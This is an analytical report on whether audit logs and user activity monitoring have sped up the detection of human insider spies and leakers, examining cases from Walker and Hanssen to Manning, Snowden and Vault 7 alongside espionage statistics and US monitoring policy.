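# Whether digital audit trails have shortened the detection of insider spies and leakers

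## How long Cold War spies went undetected, and what audit logs record

An insider is someone who misuses access that an employer or a government gave them, such as a navy radioman who sells cipher keys to a foreign embassy or an engineer who takes a company's designs to a rival. Insiders are hard to catch because they have valid passwords and often open secret files as part of their work. Someone who read a paper file in 1970 left, at most, a signature in a register, while opening the same file on a network today usually leaves a record of the username and time. US agencies now have to monitor their classified networks for signs of misuse, and many companies do something similar. It is hard to tell whether these records have shortened the time it takes to catch an insider, and the public evidence is thin.

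Two American cases show how widely the time to detection varies. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher material to the Soviet Union in late 1967, and the FBI arrested him in May 1985, about 17 years later. Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, printed a classified report on May 9, 2017, and mailed it to a news website. The FBI arrested her on June 3, less than a month after she printed it.

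The Winner and Walker cases differ in type as well as decade, so computers alone may not explain the difference in detection time. Winner's was a public leak, which the victim can see because someone publishes the material. Walker's was covert espionage, in which the recipient, here Soviet intelligence, keeps the theft hidden. Leakers could surface quickly even before there were computer networks to log. The *New York Times* began printing the Pentagon Papers on June 13, 1971, and Daniel Ellsberg, who had photocopied them, surrendered to the authorities on June 28.

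### Four dates in a case

Ellsberg had started copying in 1969, so he lasted either two weeks or well over a year, depending on which dates are compared. Keeping four dates separate avoids this ambiguity. The *first act* is the insider's first betrayal. *Discovery* is when the victim learns that information is being lost or that someone is disloyal. *Identification* is when investigators work out who is responsible. *Arrest* may come much later, since prosecutors want evidence they can use in open court. The undetected period runs from first act to discovery, and the trigger is whatever first caused anyone to look, such as a tip or an automated alert.

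Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold Moscow the names of the agency's Soviet agents, is a good example because he went undetected for so long.

| Date | Aldrich Ames | Time since first act |
|---|---|---|
| First act | April 1985 | |
| Discovery | Around the turn of 1986, as the CIA saw its Soviet agents disappearing | Under a year |
| Identification | By May 1993, when the FBI opened an investigation of him | About 8 years |
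| Arrest | February 1994 | Nearly 9 years |

Comparing Ames's nine years with another insider's three weeks is valid only if both counts end at the same kind of event. The distinction between discovering a leak and identifying its source also matters for judging technology. The CIA had known for years that something was giving its agents away, but it didn't have a name. Better records of who had read which file might have shortened the seven years between discovery and identification, but could have done little about the months before discovery. In Walker's case, discovery and identification came together, because his former wife called the FBI in November 1984 and named him.

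### What the computer keeps

An audit log is a computer's stored record of who opened, searched for, copied or printed what, and when. If an analyst prints a report on a well-configured system, the log records the username, workstation, printer, document name, page count and time. The entry remains for as long as the agency keeps its logs, but it does not alert anyone by itself.

User activity monitoring is software that records and analyzes what individual users do on a network in order to flag suspicious behavior. It may add keystrokes or screenshots to the existing log. Its main advantage is that it can compare a user's actions with normal behavior. Printing forty pages about a country would be routine for a briefer who prints that much every morning, but more suspicious for a technician who has never opened a file on that country before. The comparison only works if the agency has a record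 of what is normal.

Data-loss prevention software checks a document only when somebody tries to move it by email, web upload, USB or sometimes printer. It applies rules, such as whether the text contains a classification marking or matches a protected file. When a document triggers a rule, the software records the file, the user and the destination, and either alerts a security officer or blocks the transfer.

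Audit logs record exfiltration, which means getting information out of the place that protects it, only when the insider uses the computer to do it. In analog exfiltration, an insider copies a page by hand or photographs the screen, so the log records that the insider opened the file but not that they copied it.

Audit logs can help identify who took a document and can also help detect a theft that nobody has noticed. Once a stolen document has turned up, an investigator can search the log for everyone who printed it, which speeds up identification. Detection is much harder, because the software has to pick out one person's misuse from everyone's ordinary work before anyone knows that a document is missing. Logging should therefore have helped identification a lot and detection less.

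### How monitoring became a requirement

The American rules began as a response to WikiLeaks, a website that published a large collection of classified files from an Army intelligence analyst in 2010. The White House set up a committee, and on October 7, 2011, President Obama signed the reforms it had proposed. *Executive Order 13587* (2011), published in the Federal Register, requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run an insider threat detection and prevention program. It gave a new task force, chaired jointly by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, one year to write binding minimum standards. It also barred the new bodies from seeking out disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

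The standards followed on November 21, 2012, slightly late. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reprints them with the policy they belong to. Agency heads must ensure that user activity can be monitored on all classified networks, either by their own agency or by agreement with whichever agency runs the network. The policy describes monitoring as the use of hardware or software "to detect, monitor, and analyze anomalous user behavior," which is user activity monitoring in the sense above. A separate standard covers plain logs, requiring computer security offices to give insider threat staff their audit data, print logs and records of unauthorized removable media. The standards do not name data-loss prevention. Every employee with a clearance must sign an acknowledgment that the agency may monitor their activity, and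 a network banner must repeat the warning.

The standards require a monitoring capability, but an agency can have one for years without catching anyone. The chart in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021) lists monitoring on "at least one classified network" and monitoring on all of them as separate steps, so an agency could make recognized progress while some of its classified networks were not monitored.

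Nobody seems to publish a government-wide count of agencies that comply with the 2011 order. The natural place for one would be the annual report of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classified information. Its latest, the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), describes the order's committees and their duties but gives no count. The nearest thing to a general admission is older. The task force issued a framework in 2018, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center reprints its questions and answers about it. In them, the task force explained why it was adding new guidance when many agencies were "still working to achieve" full operation under the old standards, which were by then six years old.

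The evidence on single agencies is better, and for the Department of Energy it is fairly embarrassing. The department, which looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile, has more than 13,000 federal employees and 120,000 contractor staff. The 2012 policy gave agencies 180 days to establish a program, but Energy issued its order in June 2014, about a year after that deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Security* (2023) that the department had still not implemented seven required measures, although independent reviewers had by then made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. User activity monitoring was among the weak points. According to Defense One (2023), GAO had continuing concerns, first raised by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, about the monitoring of "all classified networks."

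As of May 2026, GAO counted five of its seven recommendations to the Department of Energy as implemented, most of them through an order the department rewrote in December 2024. The other two remained partly open, including one on the money, staff and equipment the program needs to meet the minimum standards. This is the most recent official finding on any agency's progress, and it does not establish whether the department now monitors all its classified networks.

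The Defense Department was further along. When GAO examined six of its components in 2015, all had begun to put the standards in place, but only three had developed the baseline of normal activity that the comparison described above requires. The department's December 2024 instruction, *DoDI 5205.16*, is still based on the 2012 standards. According to SecurityWeek, NASA's inspector general found that the agency's program covered its classified systems but not its unclassified ones, which make up most of NASA's systems.

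American agencies have expanded monitoring of their secret networks unevenly since 2012. A spy who worked at a monitored agency in 2016 may still have used a network that nobody was monitoring.

### How long American spies lasted

Judging whether any of this sped up detection requires knowing how long spies lasted before it. The best public source is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), which covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Herbig wrote it for a research center that the Defense Department founded in 1986 because of Walker's spy ring. Herbig sorted the 209 by when they began spying, which suits this question because sorting by arrest date would mix people who had faced quite different defenses.

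| Length of spying | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
| Less than 1 year | 14 (21%) | 10 (14%) | 14 (21%) |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 (34%) | 16 (22%) | 22 (33%) |
| 5 years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

The often-quoted last row of the table shows that the share of spies with careers of five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 26% in the 1980s group and 18% in the newest. Herbig calls the trend "a heartening finding for counterespionage." The authorities stopped 29% of the earliest group before they passed anything or within their first year, compared with about 53% of the 1980s group and 49% of the newest.

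The whole improvement in early catches was among people who began spying in the 1980s, before agencies ran their secrets over networks with systematic logging, and the rate fell slightly afterwards. The improvement also came entirely from authorities stopping people before they could pass anything. Among the remaining spies, the share who lasted five years was about the same in the earliest group (40%, or 25 of 62) and the 1980s group (42%, or 19 of 45).

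Herbig attributes the interceptions largely to young enlisted servicemen who volunteered to spy for money and were bad at it. FBI stings, in which investigators pose as the foreign buyer, account for part of the rest. The change may be smaller than it appears. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, describe a shift in the mid-to-late 1970s toward prosecuting spies in public, which they say partly caused a threefold rise in publicly known cases in the 1980s. If the government used to deal quietly with cases such as a sailor trying and failing to sell a manual, those cases are missing from the earliest column, and the 9% there is too low.

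Among spies who did pass something, a real drop appears only in the newest group, where 25% (12 of 48) lasted five years. Computers might explain part of this drop, but the monitoring standards can explain very little of it. The standards date from late 2012 and the data stop in 2015, so at most three of the twenty-five years fell under them.

Another problem with Herbig's table is that it measures how long people spied, which is neither how long they went undetected nor how long it took to arrest them. Ames counts as a long career even though the CIA knew of its losses within a year. A few months of spying can also go undiscovered for years, and in the table such a case would look as if the spy had been caught quickly. Hassan Abujihaad, a Navy signalman, passed his battle group's movements to a jihadist website in London around the spring of 2001. Police had found the plan in a London raid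 by 2004, and American authorities arrested him in March 2007, about five years after he had left the Navy.

### The spies nobody has caught yet

The data on the newest group have a more serious problem, because a list of caught spies that closes in 2015 can include someone who began in 2012 only if the authorities caught them within three years. Someone who began the same year but went undetected for ten years would be missing, and the list's compilers could not know it. This problem, called right truncation, makes recent spies look quick to catch even if detection has not improved.

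Herbig and Wiskoff acknowledge that it is impossible to know how many current spies remain unidentified. Truncation affects one of their own findings. They report that the 1990s were the first decade in which more Americans were caught spying than began, about three a year compared with two. But the count of those who began could not include anyone who started in the 1990s and was still spying undetected in 2001.

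To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose detection never improved, so that spies in every era faced the same chance of being caught each year and had careers averaging five years. Durations would then follow an exponential distribution, and the share lasting five years or more would be e⁻¹, or 36.8%, which happens to match the 37% in Herbig's earliest group. Now suppose 1,000 such spies began at an even rate over the 25 years to 2015, and we count only those caught by the end of that period.

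- The share caught by 2015 is 1 − (5/25)(1 − e⁻⁵) = 0.801, or 801 people.
- The share who lasted at least five years and were caught by 2015 is (15e⁻¹ + 5e⁻⁵)/25 = 0.222, or 222 people.
- The observed share of long careers is therefore 222/801, or 27.7%.

Of the 1,000 spies, 368 would last at least five years before being caught, but 146 of those are still undetected when the count stops. Long careers therefore make up 28% of the cases caught by then, rather than 37%, even though detection has not improved.

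The actual figure is 18%, or 12 people out of 67, compared with about 19 expected from the example. If the example's assumptions were right, chance alone would produce a result that low slightly less than one time in twenty. I am inclined not to rely on this, because the 37% is itself an estimate from only 68 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-20s to the high 40s. If it were 30%, the same calculation would give 23%, or 15 people, and 12 would not be unusual.

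The other assumptions could bias the estimate in either direction. If more of the group began in the 1990s than an even spread implies, truncation would have removed fewer of them. The assumption of a constant yearly chance of capture fits the early spies poorly. It predicts that 18% of careers end within a year, compared with 29% in Herbig's earliest group, and it allows for few careers as long as Walker's. Using that group's actual proportions, and assuming its long careers last an average of ten years past the fifth, lowers the predicted share of long careers to about 22%, again 15 people. Truncation could thus account for between half and three-quarters of the fall from 37% to 18%, leaving an improvement of between three and seven people. The same bias inflates the share of early catches, so the newest group's 49% is probably too high as well.

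The newest group also contains more kinds of offense. Classic espionage, the passing of national defense secrets to a foreign government, made up 94% of cases in the earliest group and 95% in the 1980s, but only 78% after 1990. The rest includes leaks to the press, breaches of export controls, theft of trade secrets and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Herbig attributes the change to prosecutors, who increasingly treated such conduct as espionage. Leakers tend to have short careers regardless of logs, because publication reveals the loss. In the newest group, 44% held no current security clearance when they began. Monitoring on a classified network could have caught few of them directly, although some worked through an accomplice who had access and whose activity might have shown up in a log.

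## Robert Hanssen and other spies who lasted years on networked systems

Long spying careers continued after agencies moved their files onto networks. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. In his last two years of spying, he took most of what he sold from the FBI's case database. The database logged his searches, including those for his own name, but nobody at the FBI reviewed the log until they already suspected him.

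The fullest public account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), a 31-page summary of a classified report more than twenty times as long. Its investigators interviewed Hanssen extensively and thought he lasted because the FBI's security was so poor, not because he was a master spy. He had used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB and had deposited KGB cash in a bank account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters.

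### Seven years to discovery, fourteen more to a name

Hanssen spied in three stretches. The first, for Soviet military intelligence, ended in the spring of 1981, when his wife found him in the basement reading a message from his handlers. In October 1985 he offered himself to the KGB under a false name, and over the next six years he sold it thousands of pages. Early on he betrayed the FBI's two most important Soviet sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, whom Moscow later executed. He stopped in December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, and resumed spying for the Russians in 1999.

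The FBI's first sign of any loss came in late 1986, about seven years after Hanssen began spying, when it learned that Moscow had arrested Motorin and Martynov. It might have noticed just as soon without Hanssen, because Aldrich Ames had sold the same two names in June 1985. According to *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by a commission under former FBI director William Webster, the authorities knew nothing of Hanssen's spying from 1979 to 1981 until he told them after his arrest.

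The FBI took another fourteen years to identify Hanssen. It assigned six people to investigate the two arrests, but its document controls were so poor that they could not establish which employees had had access to the cases. They therefore investigated none of them, and reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. A good audit log could have recorded who had access, but Hanssen would probably have been one of many legitimate readers, because he had worked in the unit that analyzed Soviet cases.

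### What the case database recorded

The Automated Case Support system, or ACS, went live in October 1995 and held the FBI's investigative files. Each user logged on with a personal identifier and password, so searches could be traced to a person through the log. By then Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office, where the work took a few hours a day and nobody supervised him. The FBI gave him a desktop computer connected to ACS.

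On July 25, 1997, Hanssen searched the FBI's Automated Case Support system for "HANSSEN." Over the next three and a half years, he kept checking whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for his name, his street, "dead drop" (a hiding place where a spy and a handler leave packages for each other) and "Foxstone," the park near his house where he and the Russians left signals. The published examples of these searches fall on 35 days, and on eight of them he looked up his own name or address. The latest is from January 22, 2001, when FBI surveillance teams had already been following him for weeks.

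The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs found that Hanssen used only his ordinary access rights to the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS). As a headquarters supervisor, he could open cases that colleagues had restricted to a field office. About 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions. ACS could alert a case agent with a "silent hit" when someone without access tried to view certain restricted files, but a user with valid access would not have triggered one.

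The database may well have helped Hanssen more than it helped the people looking for him. In the spring of 1999 he came across files on the FBI's hunt for a Russian mole, which agents had never meant to put on the system. Hanssen was the mole, but the files pointed to a CIA officer, whose name he learned within a day. He went back to spying partly to warn the Russians and "save" the wrong suspect, and partly because he badly needed money.

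### Why nobody read the log

The FBI reviewed audit trails only after somebody had made an allegation, so the logs could only support an existing accusation. Justice Department regulations required ACS to have an audit function, but the FBI rarely used it. Webster's commission found that some FBI systems lacked the resources for required audits, and that staff looked at the resulting logs "sporadically, if at all."

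The unread log was only part of the problem, because the FBI also dismissed warnings that did reach people. In August 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The two men later remembered the conversation differently, but the inspector general thought it justified some follow-up, and there was none. Years later, FBI computer specialists found password-breaking software on Hanssen's machine at the State Department and wrote up the incident. Hanssen said he had needed the software to connect a color printer, and he faced no consequences. The FBI might have dismissed an audit report on his searches in the same way.

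Still, both official reviews concluded that auditing would have exposed him. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General judged that it would have marked him "as someone worthy of investigation." That is hard to dispute, because one simple rule can flag users who look up their own names and home addresses, with no baseline of normal behavior. The rule would flag some curious employees, but few of them would also be searching for dead drops. The inspector general recommended roughly this kind of audit to identify employees trying to find out whether they were under investigation.

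Hanssen told the commission that he probably would not have made "the kind of queries that I was making" if the FBI had been monitoring computer use. He might have stopped searching for information about himself and kept copying whatever crossed his desk. In that case, the log would have lacked its most incriminating entries. He also thought monitoring might have prevented some of his disclosures. That would have been valuable, but deterring a spy from one method does not get him caught any sooner.

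Even a perfect review of the ACS log could have prevented only part of the damage. Hanssen's earliest published search for his own name came 17 years and 8 months after his first act of espionage. If someone had questioned him about it that week, the FBI might have caught him a little over three years sooner and prevented his last period of spying, but the executions and much of the worst damage had happened long before.

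### The wrong man and the bought file

After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI searched for another mole and decided early on that he worked at the CIA. Its suspect was Brian Kelley. Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, describes Kelley as the agency's top expert on Soviet "illegals," spies who live abroad under false identities and without diplomatic cover. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated Kelley's guilt as certain, although several senior managers had serious doubts. Throughout the search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

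In 1998 ACS could have shown which FBI employees had been looking up dead drops, but investigators had reason to check only if they thought the spy might be a colleague. Better software would not have changed their assumption that the spy worked elsewhere.

The FBI identified Hanssen by buying the KGB's file on the mole. The historian Thomas Boghardt explained in an interview on LAist that the FBI had been offering money to disgruntled Russian intelligence officers, and that one with access to the file eventually sold it for $7 million. The file didn't include Hanssen's name, which he had kept from the Russians, but it came with a recording of his voice and a plastic bag from one of his deliveries. Two FBI analysts who had worked closely with Hanssen recognized the voice, and an examiner found two of his fingerprints on the bag. The FBI then gave him a job at headquarters, where it could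 watch him, and arrested him on February 18, 2001, after he had left a package at a dead drop. The FBI had already identified Hanssen when the audit of his ACS searches became part of the evidence against him.

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), a later study by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes recruiting sources inside hostile services as "the most valuable tool for identifying moles." The drawback is that the FBI could offer money but could not choose when an officer with the right file would agree to sell it.

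### The same database, four years later

Senser (2002), then the FBI's head of security, told a Senate committee that the FBI's interim changes included "enhanced computer audit procedures". A case at an FBI center in New Jersey soon tested the changes. On November 5, 2004, an analyst walking past the desk of a colleague, Leandro Aragoncillo, saw ACS search results on his screen with the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted. She knew that his group worked on terrorism and that he had just visited family in the Philippines. She reported it to the security officer the same day. By her account, he told her there was a log he could check. He doubted that anyone would misuse the system on a screen that faced the room, and he did not check the log.

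In March 2005 the center reported a second concern, about Aragoncillo's part in the immigration case of a man named Aquino, and the FBI treated it as possible misconduct unrelated to security. Nobody audited his searches until July, eight months after the analyst's report. The FBI's counterespionage staff had the case the same day as the audit, and Aragoncillo was under arrest by September. He had downloaded or printed 101 sensitive documents, 37 of them classified Secret, and sent them to current and former Philippine officials.

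Reading the log settled the matter almost at once, but a colleague's chance glance at a screen had prompted the check. By 2007 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had made considerable progress in securing its systems, but that authorized users could still get into cases they had no legitimate reason to read. The FBI had classified the details of its new monitoring, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the log anyone was reviewing by then.

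### Ma, Martin, Kia and Rocha

Four other insiders, arrested between 2016 and 2023, also appear to have lasted a decade or more. Logs had a fair chance of catching only some of them.

| Insider | Apparent length | What exposed him | What logs could have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Ma, former CIA officer and later FBI linguist | 2001 to 2020 | Not public, but the FBI knew of his Chinese contacts before it hired him in 2004 | Nothing in 2001; some of his copying at the FBI from 2004 |
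| Harold Martin, National Security Agency (NSA) contractor | Late 1990s to 2016 | Odd Twitter messages in August 2016 | Copying and printing; the role of logs is not public |
| Peyman Kia, Swedish intelligence officer | 2011 to 2021 | A hunt for a mole, whose origin is not public | Searches and printing; the role of logs is not public |
| Manuel Rocha, American diplomat | By 1981 to 2023 | Information that reached the FBI by late 2022, from a source it has not named | Little after he left the State Department in 2002 |

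Ma's dates are the most misleading. He resigned from the CIA in 1989. In March 2001, he and an older relative, who had also left the CIA more than a decade earlier, spent three days in a Hong Kong hotel room giving secrets to at least five Chinese intelligence officers, according to *Affidavit of FBI Special Agent Chris Jensen* (2020). The officers paid them $50,000. Both men were presumably talking from memory, so there was nothing for a computer to record.

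In August 2004 Ma started work as a contract linguist for the FBI in Honolulu. Jensen lists what Ma did there, with exact dates. Ma burned images of documents on missile technology to a disc that September, brought a camera into the secure workspace on eight days in 2005, and plugged a storage device into his FBI computer three times in November 2010. The list also includes a telephone call from the day before he started, in which he said he would be working for "the other side."

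Detail like that suggests that somebody was watching at the time. Ma's 2024 plea agreement confirmed that the FBI already knew of his ties to Chinese intelligence when it hired him, and that it did so to monitor him. He therefore went undetected for about three and a half years at most, and investigators took the other sixteen to build and bring a case. The FBI also had a videotape of the Hong Kong meeting, which an undercover agent later showed Ma as supposed proof that the agent came from Chinese intelligence. The ruse suggests that the Chinese service made the tape. It is therefore reasonable to guess, though not established, that a source inside that service alerted the FBI to Ma.

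Martin took classified material home for about twenty years, on paper and in digital form, while he worked for a string of contractors. He drew attention by sending cryptic Twitter messages to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, shortly before an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. According to press reports, Kaspersky alerted the NSA. The FBI searched his Maryland home that month and found about 50 terabytes of data. Prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything to anyone.

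Martin is a better test of monitoring than Hanssen because he was a hoarder with no foreign handler, so he could not turn up in a foreign service's files or be named by a defector. Little besides workplace checks or his own mistake was likely to expose him, and the checks failed to do so for two decades. The federal monitoring standards, however, had existed for less than four of those years.

Kia worked for Sweden's security service and its military intelligence agency, and he passed secrets to Russian military intelligence with his younger brother's help. A Stockholm court sentenced him to life imprisonment in January 2023. The hunt for a mole reportedly began in about 2017, so his spying may have gone undetected for closer to six years than ten. The court heard much of the evidence behind closed doors.

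Rocha, a former ambassador to Bolivia, worked for Cuba for about four decades, but he spent about half of that time outside the State Department. He left the department in 2002, ten years before the monitoring standards came out, though he may have kept some access because he advised the American military command for Latin America for several years afterward. Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA officer, told the Associated Press that a Cuban defector had named Rocha as a spy in 2006, and that the CIA was skeptical when he passed this on. If his account is right, the government had a usable tip about sixteen years before an FBI agent, posing as a Cuban handler, got Rocha talking.

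### Whether unread logs explain the long careers

These careers do not prove that logging fails to catch spies, because the monitoring was absent, partial or unread. The official record shows that the logs from Hanssen's last years and from Aragoncillo's case held damning evidence that nobody had looked at. Ma's disclosures in Hong Kong and the second half of Rocha's career are little evidence either way, since there was little or nothing to log.

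Defenders of logging can excuse almost any long spying career by saying that nobody was reading the logs, and the claim is hard to check because agencies keep their monitoring secret. A long career on a network where analysts routinely reviewed user activity would count strongly against this defense. Martin's last few years and Kia's decade are the most likely examples, but too little is public about either man's workplace to know whether analysts routinely reviewed activity there.

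Anyone who makes this reply must also concede that a security officer has to pay people to read the logs as well as pay for machines to store them, and that those people have to be willing to suspect a colleague. The FBI had the records in 1997 and again in 2004, but both times it had no one who would open them without a prompt from outside the logs.

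## Manning, Snowden and Vault 7: bulk copying that outran detection

Between 2010 and 2016, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Joshua Schulte carried out some of the largest known thefts of American secrets. The government learned of each loss within about a year, which was fast compared with the Hanssen and Rocha cases. But all three insiders copied files in bulk and had finished most or all of the copying before anyone noticed, and logs did not alert the government to any of the thefts.

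| | Manning | Snowden | Schulte (Vault 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 250,000 diplomatic cables, plus other files | Up to 1.5 million documents, a disputed estimate | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes |
| Time spent copying | At most eight weeks for the cables, from March 28, 2010 | Months, starting in July 2012 by the official account | One day in April 2016, according to prosecutors |
| Trigger | A tip from a hacker she had confided in, May 25, 2010 | A newspaper story, June 5, 2013 | An announcement by WikiLeaks, March 7, 2017 |
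| Start of copying to discovery | About eight weeks for the cables | Nearly 11 months | About 10 and a half months |

### Manning and the missing server log

Manning, then known as Bradley, was an Army intelligence analyst at a base in Iraq. According to *United States v. Manning*, an Army appeals court decision, she sent WikiLeaks thousands of military incident reports in January 2010, while on leave in Maryland. She then sent it a State Department cable about a dispute involving Iceland, which it soon posted. On March 15 WikiLeaks also posted an Army counterintelligence report about WikiLeaks. The government therefore had good reason to suspect a leak by mid-March, about two weeks before Manning began her biggest theft.

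In late March, Manning put Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk, on her work computer. It bypassed the State Department's web portal and fetched cables straight from the server while she did other work. She burned them to CDs and took them to her quarters. According to emptywheel's *A Narrative Chronology of Bradley Manning's Alleged Leaks*, the charging document gave March 28 as the earliest date for this copying. The end date is less certain, but was no later than May 25, when Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had been chatting with online, reported her. The copying took at most 58 days, and may have taken only a few because Wget could run in the background.

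Lawyers for both sides at the court-martial agreed on a written statement of what a State Department official would say about the department's server log. According to that statement, *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (Janek, 2013), the log recorded each computer's address, the time, the item it requested and the browser it used. Wget enters its own name in the browser field by default, so a simple search could have turned up a bulk downloader. But staff reviewed the log only about once a quarter, typically to count how many organizations were using the service.

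When Army investigators sought the log in June 2010, ten months of entries were missing. According to another *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), Ellis could copy entries up to June 2009 and from April 30, 2010, onward, but found a "recording gap" in between. The gap covers the first month of the bulk copying and perhaps all of it. It also spans about three quarterly reviews, which suggests that nobody noticed the log had stopped recording, or that nobody fixed it.

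Investigators did get the firewall log, which recorded when Manning's two computers connected to the cable server but not which cables they fetched. In a third *Stipulation of Expected Testimony*, Mundy (2013) said that staff queried this log every day to check that the system was working. The system overwrote the oldest entries once its storage filled up, so the log would have held no record of a theft that went undetected for long enough.

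The count of stolen cables came largely from Manning's computers. Emirates 24/7 reported that a forensic examiner, testifying in 2011, described about 10,000 complete cables on one computer and a list of 251,288 cable record numbers. The examiner had also studied the logs of Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal web, which held hundreds of pages of her searches. According to O'Brien's *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013*, the examiner testified at trial that the logs showed someone had accessed a particular report, but not whether Manning had viewed it.

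The Army learned of the theft and the suspect's name at the same time, from Lamo's tip, and then used the logs to corroborate it. Without the tip, the State Department might not have learned that someone had copied the whole database until WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in November 2010, eight months after the copying started.

### Snowden's job as cover

Snowden was a contractor who administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. After a two-year inquiry, the House Intelligence Committee estimated that he stole 1.5 million classified documents (*Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report*, 2016). The committee said he began mass downloading on July 12, 2012.

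Like Manning, Snowden used Wget, which the NSA kept on its classified networks so that administrators could move large files over slow or unreliable connections. The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but his copying did not trigger any because someone in his position was expected to transfer that much data. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive was unusually full and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties.

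He also knew that the NSA logged everything users did on ordinary desktop computers. In August 2012 he asked for a setup in which his desktop only ran a virtual computer hosted on a server. The committee said this gave him a loophole, and found no evidence that the NSA had known about it. The public version of its review blacks out how the loophole worked.

Snowden disputes the starting date. As emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016) notes, he has said the July downloads were part of his work moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. If so, his first act came later, but probably no later than early December 2012, when he tried to set up a secure way to send documents to the journalist Glenn Greenwald. He therefore went undetected for between six and eleven months.

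When the first story appeared on June 5, 2013, Snowden's employer had been looking for him for two days because he had not returned from leave. The employer reported him to NSA security that day. His absence would probably have started an inquiry even without the news coverage, but he had already left the country with the documents.

The figure of 1.5 million documents is less well supported than the dates. Barton Gellman attacked the committee's public summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. As one of four journalists who received documents from Snowden, he has an obvious stake in the argument, but here he relies on the government's own officials. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, said the agency could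 count only what Snowden had "touched" and what he might have downloaded.

Gellman also cites state education records to show that Snowden did earn a high school equivalency diploma, which the summary had denied. The error does not affect the computer evidence, but it is a reason for caution about the committee's other claims. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics also rejected the conclusions of the full review when the committee released it that December.

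According to the committee, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of the 1.5 million documents, or fewer than 1,500. The number Snowden took lies somewhere between those two figures. The NSA kept much better records than the State Department, and its investigators used them to reconstruct much of his method. They could tell which documents he had accessed, but could not reliably count how many he took.

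### Vault 7 and the year the CIA did not know

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it named Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The top of that range is about 190 times the bottom, which suggests how little the CIA's records could establish about the amount taken.

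The tools came from a software development network that had no user activity monitoring, no thorough server auditing and no effective controls on removable drives. Its users shared administrator passwords. The task force conceded that the network had met all of the CIA's requirements at the time, even though the national standards of 2012 called for monitoring on all classified networks.

The true loss was probably nearer the bottom of the range. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, partly because that folder ran to several terabytes and would have been hard to export. At 100 megabytes a second, copying 180 gigabytes takes half an hour, while copying 34 terabytes takes almost four days.

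The CIA learned of the loss about a year after the theft, and only because WikiLeaks announced it. In October 2017, about 18 months after the theft, the task force wrote that if the thief had been working for a hostile state that kept the files secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss." It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's other specialist systems. This judgement is a guess about something that did not happen, but the agency had little reason to make itself look worse in an internal report. It implies that the CIA found out within about a year only because the thief wanted the material published.

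Within about a week of WikiLeaks' announcement, FBI agents were searching the apartment of Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had left the CIA a few months earlier. Prosecutors later dated the theft to April 20, 2016, using surviving fragments of log data and a record of when someone had last opened a backup file. They argued that Schulte had deleted other logs to hide what he had done. A jury convicted him in July 2022. The surviving data helped link a suspect to a particular day, but the CIA had not been looking at it in 2016.

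### Why faster detection can still mean a bigger loss

How much an insider takes depends on how fast they copy and for how long. A paper-era spy who smuggled out 20 documents a week for 17 years, about as long as John Walker spied, would have taken 17,680 documents. Manning copied about 250,000 cables, roughly 14 times as many, in at most eight weeks.

| | Documents | Time | Documents per day | Time to reach 17,680 |
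|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-era spy (invented example) | 17,680 | 17 years | 3 | 17 years |
| Manning, cables only, at the slowest possible pace | 250,000 | 58 days | 4,300 | 4 days |
| Snowden, official estimate | 1,500,000 | 328 days | 4,600 | 4 days |
| Snowden, if the estimate is ten times too high | 150,000 | 328 days | 460 | 39 days |

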